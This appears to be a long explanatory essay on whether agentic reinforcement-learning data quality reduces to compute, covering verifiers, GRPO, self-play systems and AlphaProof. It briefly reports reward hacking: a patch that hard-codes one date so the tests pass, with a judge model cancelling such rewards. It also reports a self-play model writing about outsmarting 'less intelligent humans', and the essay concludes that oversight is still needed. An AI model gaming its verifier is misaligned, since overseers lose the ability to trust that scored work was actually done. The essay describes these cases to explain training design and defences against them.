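# Does the Quality of Agentic Training Data Reduce to Compute?

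## Agentic training data, and what reducing its quality to compute would mean

Agentic training data is what developers use to train an AI model to act over many steps, such as when repairing a program, searching the web or filling in a spreadsheet. It consists of software environments for the model to act in, goals to reach in them, programs that score the results, and records of attempts. A large language model first learns to predict text, nearly all of it written by people. Agentic training comes later and is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

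Developers mostly have to make agentic data, unlike pretraining text, which was already on the internet. They can pay experts to write tasks, mine the history of public software projects, or let a model generate tasks and attempts. Generation by a model mainly requires computation, which developers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and which is easier to buy in bulk than expert time. This raises the question of whether enough computation could replace the experts, the real software and the careful design of the scoring. The quantities are already large. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection gathered several million tasks for a single model, kept nearly one million of them, and ran over 100 million attempts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic.

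### One task, from bug report to weight update

Suppose a date function in an open-source Python library returns the wrong day for 29 February. A user reports the bug. A maintainer corrects the function and adds a test that the old code fails. The report, the correction and the test already make up most of a training task.

The developer takes the repository, the project's folder of code, as it stood just before the correction, and packs it into a container with the operating system and libraries that the code needs. This is the environment, the software world in which the model acts, with the rules for how actions change it. The model can open a file, edit a line or run a command, and it sees only what the environment returns. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this as a partially observable Markov decision process, which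 consists of a set of states the model cannot see in full, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a rule for what the model observes, and a reward.

A task is one goal set in an environment, with a starting state and a way to score the result. Here the goal is the bug report, rewritten as an instruction. One environment can hold many tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, write that a simulated spreadsheet program might support hundreds, while a code environment more often holds just one. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes deleting the repository's log of changes before the task is used, because a model that can read the log may find the maintainer's fix and copy it.

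The verifier is the program, test suite or judging model that scores an attempt. For the date bug, it runs the tests that failed on the old code and should now pass ("fail-to-pass") and the tests that passed before and must still pass ("pass-to-pass"). SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for coding agents, uses the same rule on real bug reports from 12 Python projects, as *SERA* (2026) explains. Reflection also tests the verifier on the maintainer's own correction, and keeps the task only if the old code fails and the corrected code passes. *SWE-RM* (2025) distinguishes verifiers that execute code from verifiers in which a model reads and scores the attempt, and gives noisy test suites as one reason to want the model-based kind.

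The model then makes an attempt, called a rollout. It reads the report, searches for the date function, edits it, perhaps runs a few tests, and submits a patch. In Reflection's training run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took more than an hour. The full record of a rollout is called a trajectory. A developer can train a model to imitate successful trajectories, as Reflection did briefly before reinforcement learning began, using trajectories from an earlier version of the same model.

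The verifier then gives the patch a 1 or a 0. A patch can earn a 1 without fixing the bug. For example, the model may have written code that returns the expected answer only for 29 February 2024. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score from a verifier without doing what the task's author intended. Reflection therefore had a judging model read every patch that passed its tests and cancel the reward for any that were hacks.

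The weight update comes last. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine its behavior. The training algorithm adjusts them to make the steps in better-than-expected rollouts more probable and the steps in worse-than-expected rollouts less probable, so the update depends on how "expected" is defined.

### Why a task needs both successes and failures

The older answer was to train a second network, the critic, to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper one, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The model makes a group of rollouts on the same task, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Each rollout gets an "advantage":

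A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r_i is the score of rollout i. Take 64 rollouts of which one succeeds. The mean is 1/64, the successful rollout gets an advantage of about +7.9, and each of the 63 failures gets about −0.13. The update pushes hard toward the one patch that worked and slightly away from all the others.

If all 64 rollouts fail, or all 64 succeed, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *F-GRPO* (2026) states that identical scores within a group yield no learning signal. A task's pass rate is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts, so a task with a pass rate of 0% or 100% gives the model nothing to learn from, however many FLOP the rollouts used.

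Between those extremes, group size matters. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance that a group of 64 rollouts contains at least one success is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. The chance is 15% with 8 rollouts and 92% with 128. Groups of 64 are realistic, since *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports training software agents on 16 tasks at a time with 64 rollouts each. Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for tasks with a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, which is a similar threshold.

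So a developer can make hard tasks useful for training by using more compute, up to a point. At a pass rate of 0.2%, the same 73% chance takes about 646 rollouts instead of 64, and at a true pass rate of zero, no group is large enough. Very hard tasks also give a poor training signal. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out that the signal is noisiest when one or two lucky trajectories determine the whole update. In *sGPO*, Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) derive a rule of thumb for the useful group size that takes the least compute. It is about one divided by the pass rate, so that a group contains one success on average.

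Under the plain algorithm, a group teaches the model nothing if its rollouts all fail or all pass, but modified versions can still learn from such groups. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary perfect rollout to every group, which gives all the failures a negative advantage. The model then becomes less likely to repeat what it tried, though it still has no example of what works. Reflection subtracts a small penalty for length, so a group in which everything passes can still teach the model to be brief.

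### What makes the data good

As a working definition, the quality of agentic training data is how much it improves a model's performance on tasks held out of training, per unit of training compute. We can compare two datasets by training the same model on each, in the same way and with the same number of FLOP, and measuring how much it improves on those tasks.

In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice, with equal FLOP and equal amounts of rollout text. They changed only how they divided the data budget among environments, tasks, repeated rollouts and the density of the scoring. The success rates differed by 14 percentage points, which the amount of training compute can't explain.

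The definition has a soft spot, which is that the answer can depend on how much compute the comparison uses. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the pass rate on held-out mathematics problems, for a fixed model and fixed training data, with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, C is the compute spent, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. The study found that a training method that looks better on a small budget can have the lower ceiling. It compared methods rather than data, but data could behave the same way, and a collection that produces quick gains might have a lower ceiling than one that starts slowly. Anyone describing the quality of data should specify whether they mean how quickly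 a model improves or how high the ceiling is.

Four properties of the data affect the result: validity of scoring, difficulty, diversity, and relevance to real work. Li and colleagues use a nearly identical list (correctness, complexity, diversity, fidelity) and judge that only correctness has well-established evaluation methods.

Scoring is valid when the verifier accepts every attempt that does the job and no others. In practice, verifiers sometimes accept bad attempts and reject good ones. Weak tests for the date bug might accept a function that breaks on 29 February 1900, a date that never existed, and over-strict tests might reject a sound fix because it words an error message differently. On science questions, Reflection found that judging models were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or an answer in centimeters when the reference answer was 3.5 m/s, so correct reasoning sometimes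 earned a 1 and sometimes a 0. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines quality as the absence of such noise, which is narrower than the sense used here.

A task's difficulty depends on the model attempting it. When Reflection's run began, the model reliably solved about 10% of the competitive programming problems in the pool. By the end it solved about 70%, and many of the problems no longer provided a useful training signal. As a model improves, people or an automated system therefore have to add new tasks to the pool. A task that no rollout solves may be a good challenge for a later model, or it may be broken.

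*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to add diversity: adding trajectories in a fixed world, adding goals under fixed rules, and adding worlds with new rules. He et al. estimated how much each helps. Their fitted curves for mathematics with a code tool imply that doubling the number of environments removes about 25% of the error that more environments could ever remove. The corresponding figures are about 16% for tasks and 7% for rollouts per task. With few environments, extra tasks brought almost no gain. Repeating rollouts on existing tasks, which is what compute provides most directly, ranked lowest of the three.

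Relevance to real work is the hardest to measure. A simulated shop can run without errors, contain solvable tasks and score them correctly, yet still teach an agent habits that fail on a real shop's website. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that most people who clone websites for training produce buggy, useless copies. The definition of quality accounts for relevance only if the held-out tasks themselves resemble real work, so a developer who tests on more tasks from the same simulation will not notice the problem.

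### Three claims in one phrase

"The quality of agentic training data reduces to compute" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The strongest version of the claim is that a developer with a capable model and enough compute could keep producing better environments, tasks and verifiers indefinitely, with no further contribution from people or real systems.

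A much weaker claim is that, with everything else fixed, using more compute to generate, test or filter data improves it somewhat. This is hard to deny. Sudalairaj and colleagues had a model try every question in a mathematics collection eight times before training, which took about 7% of the baseline's compute. They dropped the questions it nearly always solved and most of those it never solved, and set the group sizes for the rest by pass rate. Training then reached comparable accuracy with 2.5 to 3.1 times less total compute, including the trial pass. Here compute improved a set of questions that already existed.

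An intermediate claim is that compute suffices once people have supplied a one-time stock of code, documents, tools and rules. This is easy to confuse with the boldest claim, that compute alone suffices. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model on tasks that it set for itself "without relying on any external data". But the system checks each task and answer with a Python interpreter, which people wrote, and it starts from a model that had already learned from human text. Whether that counts as compute alone depends on whether these earlier human contributions are counted as inputs.

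Reflection's result needs similar care. Scores kept rising as the company spent more on reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. This supports the claim about the margin across a wide range of spending. But the tasks came partly from paid vendors and public repositories, so the result doesn't show what compute would have done without them.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists have a standard tool for asking how far one input can stand in for another, the constant-elasticity production function:

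Q = (aC^r + (1 − a)H^r)^(1/r)

Q is the output, here data quality, C is compute, and H is human input. The parameter a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute. The exponent r determines how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is above 1, increasing one input alone can raise output without limit, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits how high output can go.

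Suppose a = 0.5, H = 1, and compute rises from 1 to 100. At an elasticity of 2 (r = 0.5), Q is then (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30. At an elasticity of 0.5 (r = −1), Q is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98, and it stays below 2 however much compute is added. The table also includes an elasticity of 1, where the formula becomes the square root of C × H, and a column in which human input doubles.

| Elasticity | C = 1, H = 1 | C = 100, H = 1 | C = 10,000, H = 1 | C = 100, H = 2 |
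|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30.3 | 2,550 | 32.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.9998 | 3.92 |

Output rises with compute in every row, so the claim about the margin holds at all of these elasticities and can't help us choose among them. The boldest claim needs an elasticity above 1. At 2, output is still 25 when compute is 100 and human input is zero. An elasticity of exactly 1 fits the claim that compute suffices once people have contributed something, because output is zero without human input but can grow without limit with any fixed amount above zero. The last column is relevant to deciding where to spend money. With compute at 100, doubling human input raises output by 8% at an elasticity of 2 and nearly doubles it at 0.5.

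The function lets us state the disagreement precisely, but the elasticity is hard to measure. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for a related question, how far computing power can replace researchers in the search for better algorithms. They used 27 yearly observations of four AI companies. With raw compute as the input, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which means easy substitution. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, they got −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means almost no substitution. Their conclusion for the same companies and years therefore depended on how they measured compute. Neither estimate applies to training data, but measuring the elasticity there involves the same difficulty of choosing what to count.

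Whitfill and Wu's model allows AI systems to do the researchers' work, so compute adds to the labor input as well. Similarly, if an AI model can write a task as well as an expert can, H is no longer purely human, and a low elasticity need not be a constraint. Much of the dispute about training data is about which parts of H an AI model can already produce.

### Three positions, and why a compute cap depends on them

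If compute suffices, a model can set its own tasks, check its answers with a program, and keep improving as long as it has compute. Expert work would speed up the early stages but matter less and less afterwards.

On the view that people and the world are irreducible, the model lacks knowledge of what a job requires and how real systems behave, and further computation inside the model cannot supply it. Compute can then improve the data only up to a limit, and raising that limit requires new expert work or new contact with real systems.

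One view is that compute multiplies what people have already made, turning each piece of existing code, documents and software into many tasks and trajectories. On this view, quality can improve a lot without new expert work, but how much depends on the size and variety of the existing material.

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the FLOP that may go into training a model, and how much it restrains developers depends on which position is right. If compute suffices, a cap can limit data production as well as training, provided it counts the FLOP spent generating and testing tasks. If expert work is a separate input, a developer who has reached the cap can still get more capability per FLOP by hiring more experts and building more faithful environments. He and colleagues' two runs differed by 14 points at equal compute. If compute multiplies existing material, the cap's effect depends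 largely on who holds that material and on whether developers can multiply it before the cap takes effect or with computation the cap doesn't cover.

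## The case for compute: models that set and solve their own tasks

Reinforcement learning already lets a model generate its own attempts, but people still have to choose the tasks and supply the tests or answers. Those who think compute suffices want the model to do that too. Zhao and colleagues argue that good human-written tasks are scarce, and that building large collections of them may become unsustainable as models improve. They add that if AI comes to surpass people, it may learn little from tasks people write. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes reliance on human tasks and labels as a bottleneck to developing capabilities beyond human intelligence.

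Another argument is that a fixed collection of tasks gets too easy as the model improves, whereas a model that writes its own tasks can aim them at whatever it currently gets wrong. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian et al., 2026) concludes from its experiments that "the model itself knows best what data it needs".

The precedent is self-play, in which a model produces its own tasks or opponents and learns from the results. *LongZero* (2026) traces learning without human data back to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that mastered Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, but a language model needs another way to define valid tasks and check its answers. Zhao and colleagues chose a programming language because it can express any problem that a computer can solve, and running a program shows what it returns.

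### How the Absolute Zero Reasoner works

The Absolute Zero Reasoner, from May 2025, uses one language model in two roles. The model writes tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. Every task comes from a triplet of a program, an input and an output. For example, the model might write a function that adds up the odd numbers in a list, together with the input [3, 4, 5]. The Python interpreter then runs the function to get the output, 8.

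Hiding one part of the triplet turns it into a task. In a deduction task, the solver gets the function and the input and has to predict the output, 8. In an abduction task, it gets the function and the output and has to find an input that produces 8. The verifier runs the function on the solver's answer and accepts any input that produces 8, so [1, 7] is as good as [3, 4, 5].

In an induction task, the solver has to work out a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. The proposer takes a function from the stock of earlier tasks and writes ten new inputs and a short message about what the function does, and the interpreter computes the ten outputs. The solver sees the message and five of the input-output pairs, and must write a function that also gives the right output for the other five. Testing on the hidden pairs makes it harder for the solver to pass by listing special cases.

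This arrangement supports the claim that task creation is itself a computation. To make the date-bug task described earlier, a user had to notice the bug and a maintainer had to fix it. Here, producing the correct answer takes one program run, however hard the task is. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers quickly, but recovering them from the product can take far longer. A model can therefore set abduction tasks that it can't yet solve, and that perhaps no person could, and the verifier will still score the answers correctly.

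Before a proposal becomes a task, the system checks that the program runs without an error and returns something. It rejects programs that use any of 15 forbidden modules and functions, including those for the clock, random numbers and access to the operating system. It then runs the program again and rejects it if the result has changed, because a task can't be scored reliably if its answer changes.

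Zhao and colleagues ran each program twice to save compute. A program whose output depended on a coin toss would pass that test half the time. With five runs it would pass one time in 16, so in this small respect more compute produces cleaner data.

The researchers supplied only one triplet, the identity function, which returns its input. They say the model could have started without it. Before training, the model generates a starting stock of triplets from this seed. During training, the proposer's prompt for deduction and abduction tasks includes six triplets from the stock and an instruction to produce something different. Every valid new triplet joins the stock.

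### Paying the proposer for difficulty

A proposer that earned a reward for every valid task could write trivial ones forever. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the solver attempt each task several times, and set the proposer's "learnability reward" from the solver's mean success, s:

r_propose = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The solver makes eight attempts. If none succeeds, the proposer gets 0, because the task may be impossible. If two succeed, the success rate s is 0.25 and the proposer gets 0.75. If all eight succeed, the proposer gets 0, because the solver has nothing to learn. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting. The same update trains the model in both roles.

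This formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver can still manage, although Zhao and colleagues say that it rewards tasks of moderate difficulty. The proposer receives 0.875 when the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, but only 0.5 when it succeeds four times. Later systems changed the formula. Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0*, use 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which peaks when half the attempts agree on an answer. Acikgoz and colleagues give the full reward for success rates between 25% and 75% and reduce it smoothly outside that range. The table applies each formula to eight attempts.

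| Successes in 8 | Absolute Zero | Agent0 | Tool-R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

Agent0 has no entry for zero because it counts an attempt as a success if it matches the most common answer, and at least one attempt always does. The choice of curve matters somewhat. When Acikgoz and colleagues removed the difficulty reward, their system's average score fell by 4.3 points, and when they instead replaced the smooth edges with a sharp cutoff, it fell by 3.7.

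Measuring a task's difficulty takes more compute than writing the task, because the solver attempts each task eight times and its attempts tend to be longer than the proposals. With 64 proposals of each type per training step and 500 steps, the Absolute Zero Reasoner could propose up to 96,000 tasks and make about 768,000 attempts to measure their difficulty, with no human writing the tasks or scoring the attempts.

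### Results against human-written tasks

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in code, without any human-selected questions. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, raised the model's average score on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, with the two subjects weighted equally. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparable model trained on curated data, used 57,000 human-selected questions and scored 48.6.

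However, the two systems started from different models. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. When the Absolute Zero Reasoner started from that version, it scored 46.8, which is 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero. Among models that started from the code version, the best one trained on curated data scored 44.3, but its data covered only coding. The margins are also small. One of the mathematics benchmarks is a single year's AIME competition, which has 30 questions, so one more correct answer there raises the overall average by almost 0.3 points.

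I would call this rough parity with human data rather than an improvement on it, but that is still remarkable for a system that started with the identity function.

Two other comparisons favor the compute view more clearly. The Absolute Zero Reasoner trained only on program puzzles, yet its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points when it started from the code model and by 10.9 when it started from the general one. Models trained on curated coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Self-play also brought the general model to a score of 46.8, compared with 46.7 for the developer's instruction-tuned version, which had learned from a million examples and a further 150,000 reinforcement learning pairs.

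Another possible explanation for that near-tie is that both kinds of training mostly brought out abilities the model had already acquired in pretraining. The benchmark averages can't show whether the training did this or taught the model something new.

The trend with model size matters more to the claim that compute suffices than any single score does. The code models gained 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. These figures come from the paper's text and match the differences between the printed scores, although one of its tables gives 10.5 and 13.5 for the two larger models. If the trend continued, better models would be better at teaching themselves.

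But this trend covers only three model sizes from one family, and the gain depends heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, improved by only 3.2 points, from 16.0 to 19.2. The same model gained 4.5 points when another group trained it on 8,500 human-written mathematics problems.

### Separate models, and tools

R-Zero gives the two roles to separate copies of one base model and doesn't use the interpreter. The proposer writes a mathematics question, the solver answers it several times, and the most common answer becomes the reference. *R-Zero* reports that this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1. With an untrained proposer, the score reached only 44.4, so most of the improvement came from training the proposer.

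Without the interpreter, the system no longer has a reliable source of correct answers. If the solver makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, that mistake becomes the reference answer, and training rewards it.

Agent0 keeps the majority vote but lets the solver write and run Python code. It also gives the proposer extra reward for tasks that lead the solver to do so. Xia and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 49.2 to 58.2 on mathematics. Giving the untrained model a Python interpreter raised its score to 53.2, so training accounts for 5 of the 9 points.

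The tasks got harder over successive rounds. The solver from the first round passed 64% of the tasks written in that round and 51% of those written in the third, while the average number of tool calls per task rose from 1.65 to 2.60. In the same comparison, the Absolute Zero Reasoner scored 52.6, slightly worse than the untrained model with the interpreter. This is a reason not to read too much into gains over a model without tools.

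Tool-R0's tasks come closest to office work. Its proposer generates a user's request, a set of software tools with their parameters, and the correct call. An early task might involve one tool with two parameters. By the third round, a request could specify dates, passengers, cabin class and a hotel location, and require two coordinated calls. In each round, the system generates 10,000 candidate tasks and keeps 2,000.

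Acikgoz and colleagues report that Tool-R0 raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five tool-use benchmarks from 24.85 to 47.84. Training the same model on the best of four curated datasets raised it to 46.06. However, the five scores printed for Tool-R0 average 47.3, which would reduce its lead from about 1.8 points to about 1.2. The group had not yet fully analyzed how much the results vary between runs.

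Two of their findings fit poorly with Absolute Zero's. The score fell by 17.4 points when one set of weights filled both roles, as in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. The gain also shrank with model size, from 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 3 billion, so we can't assume that bigger models always gain more from self-play. The group suggests that smaller models approach their limits sooner, and found that they stopped improving after about three rounds while the 3-billion-parameter model kept improving slowly.

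Human data also remained useful. Models trained with Tool-R0 and then on a curated tool-use dataset did better than models trained with only one of the two. This is what we would expect if self-set and human-curated tasks partly complement each other.

Other groups have extended the approach to new areas. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies it to agents that answer questions using information from an external search system. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder that writes programs to draw pictures, so a model can practice visual reasoning without a starting collection of images. *LongZero* (October 2026) applies it to reasoning over long inputs.

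The tasks in these experiments still fall short of the agentic tasks that developers pay for. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's tasks each have a single answer, with no environment to act in over many steps. In Tool-R0, about 82% of the tasks have a single correct tool call, and the verifier compares the solver's call with the proposer's, so no airline or hotel system responds. In Reflection's coding tasks, by contrast, the model works in a real repository. The models in these experiments are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger experiments may exist, but outsiders see only what the leading companies choose to publish, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*.

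### What "zero data" leaves in place

Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, define the zero-data regime as one that "starts from nothing but a base model". This regime still depends on pretraining, and Absolute Zero also depends on the Python interpreter. The systems above rely on other human contributions as well.

Pretraining contributes the most. Before self-play, the general and code versions of Qwen2.5-7B had overall averages within half a point of each other. After the same self-play procedure, with the same seed and no human tasks, the code version was 3.6 points ahead. Their earlier training differed, so how much a model gains from setting its own tasks depends partly on the human text and code it was already trained on.

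Tool-R0 starts even further along, from models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

The Python interpreter is an unusually convenient verifier because it is exact, fast and free, and gives everyone the same answer. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) therefore classes Absolute Zero as "grounded" self-play, meaning something outside the model anchors its tasks, and R-Zero as ungrounded. The paper's own method puts a few human examples back into the proposer's prompt.

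People also decided what kinds of task the model could set. Zhao and colleagues chose deduction, abduction and induction. When they allowed only deduction, the general 7B model improved by 3.5 points instead of 7, so half of the gain depended on the other two kinds of task, which the researchers had supplied.

The prompts, filters and reward formulas are less visible but can matter just as much. When Zhao and colleagues stopped showing the proposer its earlier tasks, the average score fell by 3 points. It fell by only 1.4 points when they didn't train the proposer at all, so in this system, including earlier tasks in the prompt helped more than using compute to train the proposer.

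Agent0 is a more extreme case, because removing either of two hand-written terms from its reward left the model worse at mathematics than it was before training. The untrained model scored 53.2 with the interpreter, and training with the full reward raised the score to 58.2. Without the bonus for tool use, the trained model scored 48.7, and without the penalty for repetitive tasks it scored 47.9.

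Much of the variety in Tool-R0's tasks comes from a list of 32 subject areas, such as insurance, travel and weather, that the researchers wrote. The system draws one for each task. The researchers also fixed the proportion of conversations with several turns and the number of tools available, setting both to resemble the benchmarks. Acikgoz and colleagues found that without explicit instructions of this kind, proposers write repetitive tasks from a narrow range.

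People also have to monitor what the model learns. During training, the Llama version of the Absolute Zero Reasoner generated text in which the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that self-play still needs oversight, even if it doesn't need people to write tasks.

### Inputs paid for once

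Proponents reply that none of these inputs grows with the amount of data. A developer pretrains the model once, the same Python interpreter can verify a thousand tasks or a billion, and nobody has to rewrite the three task types for the next batch. The number of proposals, program runs and attempts does grow, but these require only compute. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe their aim as shifting the burden of scaling data from human experts to the proposer and the environment.

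This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that listing the human inputs refutes the case for compute. In the production function introduced earlier, it means holding H fixed and raising C. But the reply assumes that the elasticity of substitution between H and C is at least 1. If it is lower, a fixed human contribution still puts a ceiling on what more compute can achieve. For instance, three task types may contain only so much to learn, however many examples of each the model generates.

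Each extension of this approach to a new kind of work has come with new human design. Absolute Zero needed an interpreter and three task types, Dr. Zero needed a search system, MM-Zero needed a way to draw pictures from code, and Tool-R0 needed 32 subject areas and rules for a valid tool call. If that pattern holds, developers will have to do the design work once per domain rather than once overall. The effort needed to cover the economy would then depend on how many domains there are and how much they have in common.

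A committed proponent would answer that the model could design the domain too. Zhao and colleagues suggest as future work that a model could learn to turn its proposals into valid tasks, a step people currently program, and that the web, simulators or the physical world could replace the interpreter. In Absolute Zero, R-Zero, Agent0 and Tool-R0, the researchers still designed the domain themselves.

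## The case for compute: search that turns computation into training examples

Search distillation uses computation to find solutions to existing tasks, whereas self-play uses it to produce the tasks. The model makes many attempts at each task, or a program guides it through a search, and the developer keeps the solutions that the verifier accepts. Training on these solutions makes the model more likely to produce similar ones, so the next round starts with a stronger model and solves some tasks that the previous round couldn't.

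Ordinary reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own rollouts. The main difference is that search distillation turns the successes into a dataset, which a developer can store, filter and use to train a different model.

### What search adds to a trained player

The best-known example is AlphaZero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo Zero. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network estimates a probability for each move and who will win. Before each move, the program follows several hundred lines of play, trying the probable moves first, and evaluates the positions they lead to. If a promising capture loses the queen three moves later, the search turns to other moves. The network could also play without this search, using its move probabilities alone.

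The number of times the search visits each move is therefore a better guide than the network's original probabilities. Training adjusts the network to predict those visit counts and the result of the game. The next search starts with better guesses, so it can find better moves with the same computation. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber called this kind of loop expert iteration in their 2017 work on the board game Hex. The search is the expert, and the network is the apprentice, trained to choose the same moves without searching. The loop works as long as the search finds better moves than the network would have chosen by itself.

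With language models, the search is often just repeated sampling. The model might attempt a task ten times, and the developer keeps the attempts that pass. This is simpler but weaker, because nothing redirects an attempt that has started badly.

### The price of a rare success

More attempts can make up for a low pass rate, as with groups of rollouts in reinforcement learning, but they take more compute. At a pass rate of 1%, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one success, and each success takes 100 attempts on average. At a pass rate of one in a million, each success takes a million attempts on average, and a 99% chance of at least one success requires about 4.6 million.

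*Polar* (2026) provides data for a rough estimate of the compute this takes. An open model with 122 billion parameters made 1,638 attempts at software tasks, of which 504 passed, using about 64 GPU-hours. That is 2.3 GPU-minutes per attempt and 7.6 per success. If attempts at harder tasks used the same amount of compute, a success would take about 4 GPU-hours at a pass rate of 1%. At a pass rate of one in a million, it would take 39,000 GPU-hours, or four and a half years on one GPU. The true figure would probably be higher, because hard tasks tend to need longer attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that success rates on software tasks fell steadily as the number of turns rose.

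Each failure also teaches the model very little. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information. It carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. By the standard entropy formula, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt at a pass rate of 1% and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million. The essay estimates that pretraining supplies roughly three bits per token, whereas an agent may generate a million tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. It adds that the comparison may mislead, since knowing whether a task was completed is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

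A task that the model never solves still yields no training examples, and repeated failure doesn't prove the task impossible. After a million failures, a developer can be 95% confident only that the pass rate is below about three in a million. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes the same limit with a realistic amount of compute. Repeated sampling used 272 GPU-hours, about 20% more than the paper's own method, but the extra attempts added examples only for tasks that the 480-billion-parameter teacher model solved at least once in four tries.

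Checking intermediate steps can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to solve a hard task. Suppose a task has six steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. If only the final result is checked, the model succeeds once in a million attempts on average. If a verifier can confirm each step before the model goes on to the next, the model needs an average of ten tries per step, or 60 in all. Few tasks divide so neatly, but this is why a good verifier of intermediate steps can be worth more than any affordable amount of extra sampling. A developer can also start with easier versions of the task, which raises the pass rate on the hard one.

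### AlphaProof

Formal mathematics offers both kinds of help. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, each step (called a tactic) changes a list of what remains to be proved, and a small trusted program verifies the finished proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean to build AlphaProof, a system modeled on AlphaZero. Its 3-billion-parameter network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps are left. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the search works on each part separately and favors the one that looks hardest.

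The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. It then needed a supply of statements to prove, whereas a chess program can start every game from the same position. People had written few such statements in Lean.

DeepMind therefore had a version of its Gemini language model translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. The team made several translations of each problem and repeated the process as the translator improved, ending up with about 80 million formal statements. To start the process, experts translated around 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them.

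The translator improved through search distillation. It repeatedly translated problems that already had a correct Lean version, and AlphaProof tried to prove each translation equivalent to that version. The translations that passed became training examples, and the collection grew from about 7,000 to 70,000.

On 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the final translator was right 60% of the time. A mistranslated problem can still provide practice, even if it differs from the original, because it is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

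During the main training run, a scheduler assigned statements for AlphaProof to prove or disprove. The scheduler favored new statements and those with mixed results, and allowed more search after each failure, up to a limit. The system added successful proofs and disproofs to the training data and discarded failed attempts. Even at this stage, 10% of each training batch came from the human-written proofs in Mathlib.

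Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), learning to solve them took about 80,000, and imitating the human proofs took only about 10. Producing the tasks thus used more computation than training on them. This is good evidence that computation can handle much of task creation, although the process started with a million problems that people had written.

Hubert and colleagues tested the trained system on past IMO problems and problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The best earlier system had solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems.

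| Computation per problem | Method | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
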